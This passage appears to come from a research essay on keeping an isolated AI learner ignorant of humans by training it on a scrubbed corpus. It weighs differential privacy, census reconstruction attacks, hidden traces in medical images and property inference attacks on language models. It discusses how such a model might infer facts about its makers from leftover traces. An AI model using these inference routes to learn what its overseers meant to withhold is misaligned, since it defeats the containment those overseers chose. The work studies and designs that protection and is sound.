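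A developer who trained a model on the scrubbed corpus with an existing tokenizer would therefore bring in a statistical summary of unscrubbed text. The model would have trouble recovering that summary, because it normally receives tokens as arbitrary labels, without the list of merges, and it lacks the sample text in each language that Hayase and colleagues had. But it might detect that some everyday word is a single token despite appearing only twice in a million papers, while a common chemical takes five. That would suggest that somebody built the vocabulary for different text, which is a small step towards level 5 because it is a fact about how the model came to be. The developer can easily prevent this leak by building a new tokenizer from the scrubbed corpus.

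### Traces that experts cannot see

A developer can look for all the traces described so far because people know about them. Experiments on medical images show that models can also use traces that experts miss. The scrubbed corpus would not include X-rays of patients, but these experiments are some of the best evidence of what a model can extract from data that look clean.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. Self-reported race is a social category, and radiologists had generally assumed that scans don't show it. A *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* on removing identifiers from medical images notes that human radiologists do no better than chance. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score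 to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The X-ray scores include tests on images from hospitals the models had not trained on.

The researchers then tried to explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Even a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Removing bone-density information from the X-rays made little difference, as did restricting the data to one hospital or one type of scanner. In most cases, the models performed almost as well on a ninth of the image as on the whole. They also still worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could no longer recognize any anatomy. At a resolution of 4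 by 4 pixels, performance had dropped, but some signal remained.

Later studies found part of the explanation in how hospitals take the images. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) review work showing that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray is taken, contribute a lot. They also cite *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, in which Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) predicted race using only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. For MRI scans of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the signal to regions outside the heart, including fat under the skin and flaws in the image.

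Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, got much weaker results with ultrasound videos of the heart. At a second hospital, their model predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85, but race less well, at 0.63 to 0.71. They could move the AUC for race anywhere from 0.53 to 0.85 by changing the mix of sexes or ages within each racial group in the training data. The model was apparently using age and sex as a substitute for race. Duffy and colleagues warn against treating such predictions as evidence that races are biologically distinct.

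Models can identify the hospital an X-ray came from even more reliably than the patient's race. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from three hospital systems. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 images from the US National Institutes of Health (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai in New York (99.98%). It also distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards in all 6,254 images.

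A metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right helped identify the hospital. But when the researchers divided 100 of the images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The two departments at Mount Sinai used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

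In these tests, the researchers trained the model on labels for race or hospital, which an isolated learner would not have. Sutariya and Petersen trained models only to diagnose disease, then tested how well a small added classifier could predict race from the models' internal representations. The AUC was only 0.64, or 0.62 on images from another hospital. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected the diagnoses. Their training already included several measures against bias, so models trained without them might leak more.

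However, a model will learn to recognize a trace without being given labels for it if the trace helps with the model's task. In Zech and colleagues' data, 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model trained to detect pneumonia in both sets reached an AUC of 0.93 on the mixture, but 0.81 and 0.73 within the individual hospitals. Much of its apparent skill came from recognizing the hospital. When the researchers selected images so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the AUC on the mixture was 0.74, nearly the same as the AUC at a third hospital.

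Research groups have habits, so a language model that can tell which group wrote a paper can better predict its reagents, methods and phrasing. A model would therefore probably learn to tell many writers apart, even if it never formed a theory of what a writer is.

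## What does differential privacy guarantee, and to whom?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect what a publisher releases or what a model learns. The limit holds whatever the attacker already knows. Unlike a scrubber, which can remove only the clues somebody has thought of, differential privacy doesn't require a list of clues. Researchers developed it after discovering that even totals can reveal the individual records behind them.

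### The reconstruction theorem

The simplest attack of this kind needs only two totals. If a company publishes how many of its employees have diabetes, and also how many have it excluding the director, subtraction reveals the director's diagnosis. The company could refuse to publish such an obvious pair of totals, or make its totals slightly inaccurate. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved that slight inaccuracy doesn't protect people if the attacker gets enough totals.

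They modelled a database as n secret bits, one per person, such as 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for everyone else. An attacker can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and each answer can be wrong by up to E. Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group, then finds a list of bits whose totals are all within E of the answers. For the group of people this list wrongly marks as diabetic, the true total is 0, so the answer is at most E and the list's total is at most 2E. The list therefore wrongly marks at most 2E people as diabetic, and by the same reasoning it misses at most 2E people who have diabetes. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the list is right about at least 96% of them.

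Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a real computer can run. Asking about every possible group in a database of 10,000 people would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, but this attack uses random groups, and the number of questions grows only a little faster than n, the number of people in the database. It works if the errors in the answers are well below √n. When two databases differ on a sizeable share of the people, their correct answers for a random group are typically about √n apart, so smaller errors can't hide which database is the real one. To prevent this, a publisher has to accept larger errors or answer fewer questions.

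### Reconstructing the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 308.7 million people it counted in 2010. Many of them describe a single census block, the smallest area on the Bureau's maps, which can have just one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 34 of the 180 sets of tables were enough to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

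Three published census tables are enough to reconstruct the record of the only resident of a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One shows a single resident, who is white, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and the third shows nobody Hispanic. For larger blocks, researchers wrote each published total as an equation and used software to search for records that satisfied all of them. In one Alabama block, only one set of 16 records did. With ages sorted into 38 groups, there was likewise only one possible set of records for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. Attackers can tell which reconstructions are exact using only the public tables. Those reconstructions match the file the Bureau used to make its tables, but the Bureau had already swapped some households between blocks in that file to protect privacy.

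Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected to an earlier version of these results in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its reconstructed records matched a real person's block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but it hadn't compared this with guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched somebody in a block 52.6% of the time. When they also guessed each block's most common race and ethnicity, they estimated that 40.9% of the guesses would match on all these characteristics, not far below the Bureau's figure.

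Abowd and colleagues accept that, for the population as a whole, guessing does about as well as reconstruction. They simulated an attacker who knew people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates from an accurate source and wanted to learn their race and ethnicity. The reconstruction was right for 77.9% of the people the attacker could match, and guessing the most common answer in the block was right for 76.6%. But such guesses work because neighbours tend to be alike. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people are white, anyone can guess a resident's race, even if that resident never answered the census.

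Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at 3.4 million people who differ from their neighbours. Each had a race or ethnicity that was not the most common in their block, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction. The attack matched 2.42 million of them and correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 2.30 million of those, or 95%. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 2.5% of the time, and guessing at random in proportion to each group's share of the block was right 20% of the time.

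That reply to the objection about chance is convincing, but it doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do. Using commercial data from around 2010, which were often out of date or incomplete, the attacker could match only 587,000 of these people, though again with 95% accuracy. The experiment also revealed only race and ethnicity, which neighbours often know anyway. *It's None of Their Damn Business* points out that nobody outside the Bureau is known to have used census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles adds that an investigator would give up after realizing that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. But most of the errors are in exact age. In the latest version, 46.6% of the reconstructed records match the original census responses exactly, and 91.9% match if age only has to fall in the right group.

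*Anonymization*, a review of the field, describes the census experiment as the only known successful attack of this type on real published statistics. The experiment shows that the theorem matters in practice, at least for an agency that publishes hundreds of statistics per person.

### The definition

Abowd and colleagues asked what an attacker could infer about people if their own records had been missing. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith had turned that comparison into a formal definition in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A computation M that involves some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

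Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must hold whichever dataset has the extra record. Epsilon (ε) bounds the change, so a smaller epsilon means more protection. At ε = 0, the output can't depend on the data, which protects everyone but makes the computation useless.

Suppose an observer wonders whether a particular person's record is in the dataset. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the observer's odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.5 this factor is 1.65, so an observer who began at 50% could become at most 62% confident, and one who began at 10% could reach about 15%. The limit holds no matter how much computing power the observer has or what other information they obtain, including a voter list published ten years later.

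Many applications use a looser version, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Delta (δ) is roughly the probability that the stricter limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a program that published one random record out of n would satisfy this definition with δ of about 1/n.

Both versions have a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. No computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. A company could therefore release a privately trained model and let people question it as long as they like.

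### Adding noise to a count

The standard way to publish a number privately is the Laplace mechanism. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. Adding or removing one patient changes this count by at most 1, which is called its sensitivity. The hospital adds random noise x with probability density

(1/2b) exp(−|x|/b),

where the scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. At ε = 0.5, the scale is 2.

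Suppose the true count is 101 if a particular patient is in the data and 100 if not, and the hospital publishes 104. The noise was 3 if the patient is in the data and 4 if not. The ratio of the noise density at 3 to the density at 4 is exp(−3/2)/exp(−4/2) = e^0.5, or about 1.65. No other published number could be more revealing, because its distances from 100 and 101 differ by at most 1.

The noise stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. An error of 6 hardly matters for a count of 10,000, but it can make a count of 10 useless, so this protection reduces relative accuracy most for small places.

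The Census Bureau used a more elaborate system of this kind for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied it to the 2010 data, the attack's accuracy on people who differed from their neighbours fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing at random in proportion to the block's population. Swapping half of all households between locations would have left it at 78%. But the system also made the data for small places less accurate. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8% of the protected records still matched a real resident's sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 74% of the records that the researchers reconstructed from the 2010 tables.

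The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, but it is no longer allowed to. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, 2026, forbids adding noise to any of the Bureau's statistical products. The Bureau must instead make its statistics coarser, for example by rounding or combining categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order's stated aim is accurate and objective information. Bureau officials have conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

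Coarser statistics can still reveal exact records. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that six other researchers also signed, describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. Suppose, to put numbers on the example, that the government publishes only these combined totals:

- Both firms in North Bend have 17 employees.
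- Both firms in South Bend have 28.
- The two breweries have 32.
- The two publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, have 20.

Adding the last two totals gives 52, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's 28 leaves 24, so the North Bend brewery has 12 employees, and the other three numbers follow. Some of the signatories helped invent differential privacy or introduce it to the census, so they have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the algebra. Adding noise to the totals would prevent this exact solution because the four equations would no longer hold exactly.

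### Many questions and many records

A publisher can use up the protection by answering too often. If the hospital published the same count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and usually recover the exact number. Under the definition, each answer can multiply an observer's odds by up to e^ε, so the epsilons add up, a property called composition. At ε = 0.5, 100 answers have a total epsilon of 50. The odds could then change by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee no longer provides any meaningful protection.

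Publishers therefore set a total epsilon, called a privacy budget, and divide it among their answers. With a budget of 1 and 1,000 counts to publish, each count gets an epsilon of 0.001 and noise of scale 1,000. Dinur and Nissim found the same conflict between the number of answers and their accuracy, but now the publisher can calculate the loss of accuracy in advance.

Simple addition often overstates the total, because it assumes that every answer shifts the odds as far as possible in the same direction. Accepting a small delta allows a better estimate. For 10,000 computations at ε = 0.01 each, addition gives 100, but a more careful calculation gives about 6.3 with a delta of one in a million. Training a model involves a great many small computations on the same data, so without the better estimate, the calculated guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

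The protection also weakens when several records reveal the same thing. Suppose four members of a household catch the disease together. To hide whether the disease reached that household, the guarantee must cover all four records. Removing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k records can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). This bound is called group privacy. At ε = 0.5, it is e², or about 7.4, for the household's four records, and e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for 20 records. The bound is only an upper limit, so there may be no leak even when it is high, but the guarantee no longer rules one out.

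### Training a model privately

The same idea can limit what a language model learns from any one piece of its training data. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the model to predict an example better. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each.
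2. It clips any gradient longer than a limit C by shrinking it to length C. If C is 1, for instance, it divides a gradient of length 5 by 5. No example can then have more than a fixed influence on the step.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise from a bell curve, in proportion to C, to each number in the total.
4. It divides by the batch size and uses the result to adjust the parameters.
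5. It adds the step's privacy cost to a running account. The cost is lower than it would be without random batches, because most examples are not in any given batch.

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, so computing and clipping a separate one for each example is extra work. Developers also have to use enormous batches because of the noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters that was trained with differential privacy from the start. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it the first language model of that size trained this way. Its batches contained about 518,000 examples, and the noise on each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.61 × C before averaging, where C is the length of the longest gradient that clipping allows. Averaging reduces that to about a millionth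 of C, but across a billion parameters the noise has a total length of about 0.04 × C. In a batch a thousand times smaller, the same noise would have a length of about 37 × C.

VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps gave a total epsilon of at most 2.0 and a total delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. To test for memorization, the researchers took roughly a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They found no exact copies and no near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every Gemma model that Google had trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount. The test is strong evidence that VaultGemma doesn't reproduce its training text, but a model can learn a fact without memorizing the passage that states it.

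The protection made VaultGemma considerably weaker. It answered 11% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, while a similar-sized Gemma 3 model without the protection answered 40%. On a set of easier science questions, the scores were 52% and 71%. Sinha and colleagues liken VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong when it writes freely. They had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, then used software to check each claim against the corresponding Wikipedia article. The Wikipedia articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and about 50% of the ordinary Gemma models' claims. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before any of these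 articles existed. The software often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but in a separate comparison of models trained with and without differential privacy, the judges also found more errors in the models trained with it.

Ramesh and colleagues then tested how often a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over a set of invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared only once in the data. At an epsilon of 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times, or 900 times over the 15 passes. At an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of them. These thresholds come from a small experiment and don't apply directly to larger ones. VaultGemma learned plenty of facts at an epsilon of 2, because its huge batches averaged out much of the noise. In both cases, though, private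 training suppresses rare facts much more than common ones.

### The unit of privacy

Each of these guarantees covers one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. This choice, called the unit of privacy, determines who or what the guarantee protects. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, very roughly 750 words. If only one such sequence mentions somebody's illness, an epsilon of 2 means that seeing the finished model can raise an observer's odds that the sequence was in the training data by a factor of at most about 7.4, ignoring the tiny delta. An observer who started out thinking the probability was 1% could end up at no more than about 7%.

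But the same illness might come up in twenty emails or in several copies of a news story. Sinha and colleagues note that their training data could include the same document up to seven times, and that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. By the group privacy rule, the bound for seven copies is e¹⁴, or 1.2 million. Long documents have a similar problem because they fill several sequences. A paper in the scrubbed corpus with 200 sentences of 150 characters would be about 7,500 tokens long and fill at least eight sequences, so the bound for the whole paper would be at least e¹⁶, or 8.9 million. VaultGemma might still reveal nothing about such a paper, as the memorization test suggests, but its formal guarantee does not ensure that.

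A developer can choose a larger unit than a single sequence, such as a whole document. The algorithm would then clip the combined gradient of all the document's sequences, so that a long paper had no more influence than a short one. To protect a person, the developer would have to find everything that person wrote and every passage about them. That is feasible for a phone company with numbered accounts, but much harder for text from the web, where people appear in documents that others wrote. Some of those passages don't use the person's name, and scrubbers struggle to find them too.

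Larger units also make training harder, because there are fewer of them. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens would fill almost 13 billion sequences, so a batch of 518,000 was a tiny random sample. The scrubbed corpus has only a million papers, so if the unit were one paper, a batch of that size would include more than half of them, and training would lose most of the privacy benefit of random sampling. The developer would have to add more noise, train for fewer steps or accept a larger epsilon.

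For the scrubbed corpus, a unit of one paper would protect a detail that appears in a single paper, such as an odd temperature that hints at the local climate. The unit would have to include all of a scientist's papers to hide that scientist's favourite reagents, and everything a laboratory published to hide the laboratory's habits. Even then, the guarantee would not hide a habit that nearly all scientists share, because other laboratories' papers would still reveal it.

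## Can differential privacy hide a fact about humans in general?

Differential privacy is designed to let analysts learn facts about a whole population, since that is usually why they analyse data. Dwork's standard example is a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads it may raise the premiums of a smoker who took part. But the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record, and smokers who took no part would face higher premiums too. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from adding one's own record, so the guarantee holds even though the insurer has learned something about every smoker.

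Differential privacy reduces accuracy very little when the dataset is large. Suppose a study includes 10,000 smokers, of whom 15% develop cancer. At an epsilon of 0.5, the Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale 2 to the count, which changes the percentage by about 0.02 points. Random variation in who joined the study causes a typical error of 0.36 points, 18 times as much. With a million smokers, the noise would shrink to 0.0002 points, and each smoker would have the same protection. A large corpus therefore reveals population facts more precisely than a small one at the same epsilon.

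### Dalenius's goal and why it fails

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stronger standard, under which nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they couldn't learn without it. A developer who wants to keep an AI ignorant of humanity has a similar goal. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet Dalenius's standard if the observer may have auxiliary information.

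The height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, illustrates the problem. Suppose a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and somebody has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little by itself, but together with the database it gives her exact height. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, which *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) called contrary to intuition.

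The proof constructs such a remark for any useful release:

1. The release teaches an observer some answers that nobody could have guessed beforehand.
2. An imaginary helper who can see the database picks a secret from it, such as a diagnosis, and writes it as a string of bits.
3. The helper condenses the answers into an equally long string, which looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the release.
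4. The helper flips each bit of the secret wherever the second string has a 1, and gives the result to the observer as a hint, along with the recipe for condensing the answers.
5. The observer learns the answers from the release, condenses them in the same way, and flips the bits back.

The hint alone is almost useless, because the helper has in effect encrypted the secret and the release contains the key. In the simplest version of the proof, the unpredictability of the answers, measured in bits, must be a little more than three times the number of bits in the secret. Adding noise to the release doesn't solve the problem. Dwork and Naor extend the proof to noisy answers by using a kind of error correction, which lets the helper and the observer compute the same key from slightly different answers.

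They admit that this observer is "arguably contrived", and they don't conclude that protecting privacy is hopeless. Nobody is likely to give an isolated learner a hint encrypted with its own training data. But ordinary remarks can reveal facts in the same way as the one about Gross. Suppose a user tells the learner that the air pressure in their laboratory is a third below standard. From the scrubbed corpus, the learner knows the standard pressure and how pressure falls with height, so it can infer that the laboratory is roughly three kilometres above sea level, even if no paper in the corpus mentions the user or the laboratory.

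Dalenius's goal resembles a standard that cryptographers do achieve, in which an eavesdropper learns nothing about a message's contents from its encrypted form. Dwork and Naor explain that encryption works because the recipient has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't. With a database, the intended user of a release and the person who might misuse it can be the same. The scrubbed corpus has an acute version of this problem, since the developer wants the same model to learn chemistry from the papers but nothing about humans.

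### No free lunch

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved a "no free lunch" theorem. No method can release useful results and also guarantee privacy without some assumption about how the data arose. A useful release must let an observer tell apart at least two possible datasets. If the first dataset occurs only when some secret is true, and the second only when it is false, an observer who knows this can read the secret off the release. The only way to rule out this attack is to assume that the data and the secret aren't linked in this way.

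Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are independent. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that a method is differentially private if and only if it limits what the output reveals about each record for every data distribution in which the records are independent. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also defined a stricter alternative, free-lunch privacy, which drops the assumption of independence. It requires any two datasets, however different, to produce nearly the same output, so it leaves almost nothing to learn from that output.

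In data on infectious disease, one person's record can depend on another's. Group privacy can cover a household that falls ill together, but Bai, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* that one contagious person can affect everybody in the data. To be sure of removing every clue to that person's illness, a hospital would have to delete all the records. If the output had to look much as it would with no data, it would be useless. The same problem arises when hiding facts about humans in the scrubbed corpus, because humans wrote every paper in it.

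### The numbers for the scrubbed corpus

Suppose a developer trains a model on the scrubbed corpus with an epsilon of 2 and one paper as the unit of privacy. If k papers reflect a secret, the group privacy rule implies that the trained model can shift an observer's odds about that secret by a factor of at most e²ᵏ. The same limit applies to anything the model can infer from its own parameters. The table compares this with a much stricter epsilon of 0.1.

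| Papers that reflect the secret | Largest change in odds at ε = 2 | Largest change in odds at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 403 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 490 million | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | a number with 869 digits | a number with 44 digits |

If the scrubber missed a name in three papers, an epsilon of 2 limits the increase in the odds of a guess about that name to a factor of e⁶, or about 400. How much this protects the secret depends on how plausible the guess already was. A guess with a prior probability of one in a million could rise to at most 0.04%, but one that started at 1% could rise to 80%. For a fact that 1,000 papers reflect, the limit is e²⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to give any practical protection.

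To limit the change in odds to a factor of 2 for a fact reflected in all million papers, a developer would need an epsilon of ln(2)/1,000,000, or about 0.0000007. Suppose the developer published only one number at this epsilon, the share of papers that treat 20 °C as a normal room temperature. One paper can change this share by at most about a millionth, so the developer would have to add noise with a scale of 0.000001/0.0000007, or about 1.4. The true share must lie between 0 and 1, but if it were one half, the published number would fall outside that range 71% of the time. A larger corpus would not reduce the noise, because each paper's effect on the share and the required epsilon would shrink in the same proportion.

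Training a useful model under this limit is impossible for the same reason. The limit covers the whole corpus, so it applies to the difference between training on a million papers and training on none. A procedure that produced a competent chemistry model 90% of the time would have to produce one at least 45% of the time without any papers.

These figures leave out delta, the small allowance that private training normally requires. For k papers, the delta in the guarantee grows to

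δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With VaultGemma's values, an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the delta for three papers is about 7 in a billion, so the limit of 400 still holds except with a tiny probability. For 13 papers, the delta exceeds 1, and every model satisfies the inequality because no probability is greater than 1. By this simple calculation, the guarantee stops protecting a secret long before the secret appears in 1,000 papers, though more careful accounting might extend it somewhat.

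### What private training hides in practice

Experience with VaultGemma suggests that a model trained with differential privacy still learns common facts, which the privacy guarantee does not protect. Google wrote in its announcement that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide relevant information if many sequences contain it.

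In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi found that repetition also affects whether VaultGemma memorizes text word for word. Google's own test found no memorization, but it used randomly chosen passages, most of which probably occurred only once. Diwan and colleagues instead chose about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma continued these passages with the exact next 50 tokens 7.6% of the time, or 9.8% when given five attempts. In one case it completed a long code of random-looking digits and letters that nobody could guess.

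A Gemma 2 model without differential privacy scored 10.9% on the first attempt. Some of the difference may come from size, since this model has about twice as many parameters and larger models tend to memorize more. The researchers couldn't check how often the passages appear in Google's training data. But the test shows that a model can satisfy a strict privacy guarantee for each sequence and still memorize text that occurs often.

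Private training can also hide more than it guarantees, because the added noise may keep a model from learning even common facts. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts from random starting parameters, as a developer would train the isolated learner, and it did worse than a version already trained on English. At an epsilon of 1,311, far too large for any meaningful guarantee, the model trained from scratch learned only facts that appeared at least 30 times in each pass through the data. At the stricter settings it learned none, even when they appeared 60 times per pass.

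A developer who used this effect to hide facts about humans would risk hiding chemistry too, because the noise affects both in the same way. A compound's melting point might appear in 50 papers, while room temperature plays a role in hundreds of thousands. Increasing the noise would therefore probably hide the melting point before it hid room temperature. The exception would be a fact about humans that leaves so faint a trace in each paper that even a million papers barely reveal it.

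Differential privacy is more useful against rare missed mentions. In the earlier example, a scrubber with 99% recall left about ten of an institute's 1,000 mentions. If those ten were in different papers, an epsilon of 0.1 would limit the change in odds to a factor of 2.7, which meaningfully protects the institute's name. However, the guarantee is too weak to protect a name that the scrubber misses in hundreds of papers. Even if private training hid every name, the 100,000 missed mentions in the whole corpus would together reveal that the makers have names and belong to institutions. Differential privacy can therefore help hide the particular people and institutions of level 5, but it does little to hide the more general facts of levels 1 to 4.

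### Inferring the properties of a training set

Businesses also want to hide facts about a dataset as a whole. For example, a hospital may not want competitors to know how many of its patients have HIV. Inferring such facts from a trained model is called property inference, and researchers have tested whether outsiders can do it.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, trained language models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors. In different versions of the dataset, 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. The attackers could only send prompts to the model. They had it write thousands of new conversations from openings such as a patient greeting the doctor, then used GPT-4o to label each patient's sex and estimated the female share from the labels. With a Llama 3 model that had learned to continue whole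 conversations, the estimates were off by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points on average. About 500 generated conversations were enough to bring the error below 2 points.

The attack was much less accurate on models that had learned only to write the doctor's replies, where the average error for Llama 3 was 6 to 24 points. The patient's sex mostly shows in the patient's own words, which this kind of training doesn't teach the model to produce. In a second attack, which used more background knowledge, the attackers trained dozens of their own models on similar conversations with known shares of women. They recorded how often certain words appeared in the output and fitted a formula that predicts the share of women from those frequencies. This reduced the error to between 7 and 11 points. For an older Llama model, the most informative words included "ovaries" and "spotting", so deleting the word "female"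 from the data would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

The attackers could also estimate how common some medical conditions were in the training data. Mental disorders came up in 5.1% of the conversations, and the estimates from Llama 3 were off by 0.6 percentage points. Childbirth came up in 10.6%, and the estimates were off by 4.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to write about childbirth.

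These models were trained without differential privacy, but it would probably not have helped much. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, cite earlier work in which differential privacy gave only limited protection against inferences about a whole dataset. They tested a different defence, extra training that pushes the model to write about male and female patients equally often. This raised the first attack's error from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, no better than always guessing 50%. The error of the attack based on word frequencies rose from 3.3 points to between 7 and 8, which was still better than guessing.

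This defence would not keep an AI ignorant. It changes what the model writes so that an outsider learns less, but the model may still have learned the true share. The experiments are better evidence of how easily a model picks up a fact about a whole dataset without anyone trying to teach it.

### Pufferfish and attribute privacy

Some privacy frameworks let a developer choose which facts to protect. Kifer and Machanavajjhala followed their theorem with one called Pufferfish, which makes the necessary assumptions explicit. The developer specifies three things:

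- a list of possible secrets, such as "the makers are comfortable at 20 °C"
- pairs of secrets that an observer should not be able to tell apart, such as 20 °C and 10 °C
- a set of possible worlds, each of which gives the probability of every dataset that might have arisen.

A method M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every world θ on the list, every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ that are possible in that world, and every output ω,

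Pr[M(data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data) = ω | s₂, θ].

This resembles differential privacy, but it compares two possible facts about the world rather than two datasets that differ in one record. By Bayes' rule, the output can change an observer's odds between the two facts by a factor of at most e^ε, however many records reflect them. This guarantee is much closer to what the developer of a scrubbed corpus needs.

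*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) adapts Pufferfish to protect properties of a whole dataset, and distinguishes two cases. In the first, a hospital might want to hide the share of its own patients who have a disease, even though everyone knows how common the disease is in the population. In the second, a drug company might want to hide how well its new drug works, which is a fact about the process that generated the data. Facts about humans belong to the second case because they would influence any papers that humans wrote, including papers outside the corpus.

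A general way to achieve Pufferfish privacy is to compare a result's possible values under the two secrets and add enough noise to cover the difference. Suppose the developer wants to publish the average temperature of experiments done at room temperature. If that average would be 20 °C in worlds where the makers like 20 °C and 10 °C in worlds where they like 10 °C, the difference is 10 degrees. Limiting the change in odds to a factor of 2 requires noise with a scale of 10/ln(2), or about 14 degrees. The melting point of copper is the same in both worlds, so it requires no noise. Ordinary differential privacy can't make this distinction because it treats every result that depends on the records the same way.

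The noise also damages any science that depends on the secret. A chemist who reads that a reaction took three hours at room temperature needs to know that temperature. Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that confidential properties are usually unrelated to a model's purpose. For example, a company's chatbot doesn't need data on how much its customers earn. But facts about humans are much harder to separate from a million papers that humans wrote.

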